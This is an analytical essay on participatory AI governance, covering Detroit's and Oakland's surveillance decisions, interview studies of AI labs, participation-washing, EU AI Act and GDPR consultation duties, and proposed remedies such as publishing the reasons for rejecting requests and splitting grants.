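In September 2020, the activist Tawana Petty told Detroit's city council that the city was using racially biased facial recognition on Black residents while predominantly white cities were banning it. The council extended the contract, and councillor James Tate explained the vote by saying that victims of crime wanted every tool that might bring justice. Pandey and Saxena say the council treated a charge of racial injustice as a preference that could be outweighed.

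Tate may instead have understood Petty and disagreed. Amsterdam's officials had a clear written request to end their welfare-fraud project and continued anyway. Better records would help when officials misunderstand people, but not when they understand and refuse.

Affected people's knowledge can also get lost when someone else speaks for them. Delgado and colleagues found that one technology company asked its own employees to speak for their demographic groups. Another team, designing a health-counselling bot, hired actors to play patients to explore what caregivers might need. An actor can show whether a conversation sounds natural, but is unlikely to mention a problem the team has never heard of.

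### The sponsor keeps the decision

Companies and agencies often want people's views without wanting to change their own plans. *Going public* (Groves, Peppin and colleagues, 2023) draws on interviews with nine people who worked in commercial AI labs and three outside experts, held between September 2022 and January 2023. The interviewees mostly liked the idea of participation but said it was expensive, nobody was clearly responsible for it, and companies did not reward staff for doing it. The paper concludes that participants gained no decision-making power and had little lasting effect on the labs.

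If a company has already decided what the answer should be, participants can only confirm it. One interviewee at a large company recalled being told to "go back and get a different answer" from participants.

Commercial secrecy makes the choice of problem harder to challenge. One interviewee thought that publishing details of a participatory method might give away intellectual property, and others worried about publicity. A company that hides a product until launch also can't easily ask outsiders whether the product should exist.

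Deadlines push participation towards small questions. A researcher in industry told Delgado and colleagues that "participatory" often meant two hours. Other interviewees had to fit their work to management targets, university semesters or the length of a grant. Product teams told Groves and colleagues that people gave clearer feedback when the discussion had a specific goal, but one company's broad public discussion of AI models lacked focus, and the company saw little use in it. This leaves companies with an awkward choice between involving people early, when the purpose of a product is still open, and involving them later, when they find the product easier to discuss.

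Groves and colleagues also placed the methods their interviewees mentioned on Arnstein's ladder of participation, with community-based system dynamics among the forms of tokenism. That label seems harsh for Hovmand's version, in which a community learns to build its own models, but it is fairer when a company holds the workshops, keeps the diagram and makes the decision alone.

Twelve interviews are too few to show what is typical, and these took place just as ChatGPT was changing the industry. Anthropic and OpenAI have since published detailed accounts of how they consulted the public, so companies are not always secretive. But staff at both companies still decided which of the public's ideas to adopt.

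### When taking part looks like agreeing

A consultation that changes nothing can still benefit the organisation that ran it. Sloane, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning*, warn of "participation-washing" and distinguish participation as work, as consultation and as justice. Suresh and colleagues illustrate the distinction. Participation as work includes a company training a model on people's data, perhaps without asking or paying them. A one-off focus group is participation as consultation. Participation as justice requires a lasting relationship in which communities help decide whether to build a model at all.

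A company could call its product "participatory" for any of these reasons. A city council reading the brochure might think residents had debated whether the system should exist, when the company had only paid people to label images.

The interviewee who was told to get a different answer also described how a company could come to feel that it had acted responsibly: "we talked to some Black people. And they said it's fine." Both remarks come from one person, so they are not evidence that the practice is widespread. Still, the worry is much older than AI. Birhane and colleagues quote a French poster from May 1968 that conjugates "to participate" through "I", "you", "he" and "we", and ends with "they profit". Researchers have reported similar problems in climate projects.

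An interviewee in Delgado and colleagues' study defended limited participation, saying that two hours was better than nothing. That may be right if the organiser would otherwise have asked nobody, and if even a small improvement helps people. It is less convincing when residents are already campaigning against a system, because a short workshop could help the system's supporters claim that the community has had its say. Delgado and colleagues accept that some participation can be worse than none.

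### What the law requires

The recitals of the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, cover participation more than its binding articles do. Recitals explain the law's aims but do not create duties. *Participatory AI and the EU AI Act* (Ullstein, Jarvers and colleagues, 2025) compared the two.

| Subject | What the recital suggests | What the article says |
|---|---|---|
| Managing risk | Involve experts and outside stakeholders when relevant | Consider likely harm to children and other vulnerable groups |
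| Assessing effects on fundamental rights | Organisations using the system could involve affected groups | Assess the risks to affected groups |
| High-risk AI at work | Inform workers | Inform workers |
| Codes of conduct | Involve stakeholders as appropriate | Promote stakeholders' participation, under codes that are voluntary |

*The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act* (2024) found no binding duty to do more than inform people. It reports that the European Parliament's draft included some participation in the assessment of fundamental rights, but the final law mentions participation only as a possibility and does not specify how an organisation should identify the affected groups. National law or general human rights principles could still require more.

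The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, comes closer to requiring consultation. An organisation that must assess the risks of using personal data "shall seek the views" of the people concerned or their representatives, but only "where appropriate", and it does not have to follow those views. The consultation is about a planned use of data, so the organisation has probably already chosen the purpose by then.

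Ullstein and colleagues point out that organisations could use participation to meet duties the AI Act does impose. For example, affected people could help a developer work out which risks are foreseeable, or which remaining risks are acceptable. These questions are important, but they arise only when somebody already wants to build the system.

The EU seems unlikely to adopt a stronger duty soon. Elmqvist and colleagues report that it has begun to roll back parts of the AI Act because of concerns about competing with the United States and China.

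American federal policy is even weaker. The Algorithmic Accountability Act, a bill introduced in Congress in June 2025, would require developers to "meaningfully consult" relevant people when they assess an algorithm's impact. A 2023 executive order directed federal agencies to engage with affected communities, but the White House has since revoked it. The government's risk management framework for AI encourages such engagement but does not require it.

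### A right to stop the purchase

In Oakland, California, a campaign against a surveillance centre led the city to create a Privacy Advisory Commission in 2016. Under a later ordinance, city departments can't acquire surveillance technology until the commission reviews it and the city council approves it. To approve it, the council must find that the benefits to the community outweigh the costs and that civil rights are protected. Departments must then report every year on the technology they use.

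Pandey and Saxena consider this the most successful of their three cases because the law makes consultation a condition of the purchase. They also value the commission's independence from the police and the requirement that the city justify buying the technology, instead of residents having to justify stopping it.

The commission only advises, however, so residents depend on elected councillors to stop a purchase. Its nine members were volunteers with no full-time staff. In 2021 a lawsuit accused the police and the City Attorney's Office of breaking the ordinance by withholding documents the commission had requested. Pandey and Saxena give no example of a technology that Oakland refused to buy, so their account doesn't show that the ordinance changed what the city bought.

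By 2021, 25 places had passed laws for public oversight of surveillance. Detroit's law, which followed years of protest, requires a public hearing and a council vote before the city uses new surveillance technology. But the police can continue or expand surveillance without approval in "exigent circumstances", which the police define.

### Other remedies

Independent facilitators could make it harder for sponsors to steer a discussion, but only one of the 26 articles that Lupetti and colleagues reviewed reported using professional facilitators from outside the research team. That article described the design of a guide for discussing public AI projects at an early stage.

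*From Fitting Participation to Forging Relationships* (2024) studies how "brokers", its term for people who do this kind of work, handle differences in power. Brokers can also keep developers and participants from talking directly. One AI researcher told Delgado et al. that HCI colleagues had talked to participants a lot, "but I hardly got to talk to them at all". A facilitator chosen by the community, working with developers who attend in person, would reduce both problems.

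Organisers could also publish their reasons for rejecting participants' requests. OpenAI has tried part of this by sorting the changes that came out of its public exercise into those it adopted, postponed or rejected. Pandey and Saxena want public agencies to publish dissenting testimony and demands not to use a system. Publishing reasons would not force anyone to change a decision, but it would let a journalist or councillor see whether a refusal was based on cost, on the law or had no clear basis. Participants should write their own objections, because an agency's summary could again lose the point. Mushkani's online collection similarly keeps critical comments separate from a project's entry so that later edits can't erase them.

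Some communities have gained influence by controlling data that developers need, as the Māori community did with its language recordings. In a translation project that Ullstein and colleagues describe, more than 400 people from at least 20 countries helped produce data and tests for over 30 African languages. The project's researchers could not have done this alone, so the contributors had a much stronger position than most participants have.

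Controlling money could help people who have no data to withhold. For example, a funder could give a tenants' organisation the budget for a housing project and let it decide whether to hire software developers or housing advisers. The organisation would still have to answer to tenants who disagreed with its leaders. Few AI projects seem to have tried anything like this.

The earliest remedy would be to involve people before funders award money. Bondre points out that funders usually pay for technical solutions, so a team that concludes it shouldn't build one may lose its income. One project in Lupetti and colleagues' review created a community panel to assess the social impact of research proposals. This involved the public before the research began, but the panel still judged other people's ideas.

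A funder could go further by splitting a grant in two. It might spend $50,000 of a $500,000 grant on defining the problem with the people affected, and promise the rest to whatever solution they and the researchers chose. If they decided that a housing office needed more caseworkers and no model, the rest of the grant would pay for them. The researchers would need a guaranteed salary for the first stage and no financial stake in the second, or they would still have a reason to recommend an algorithm.
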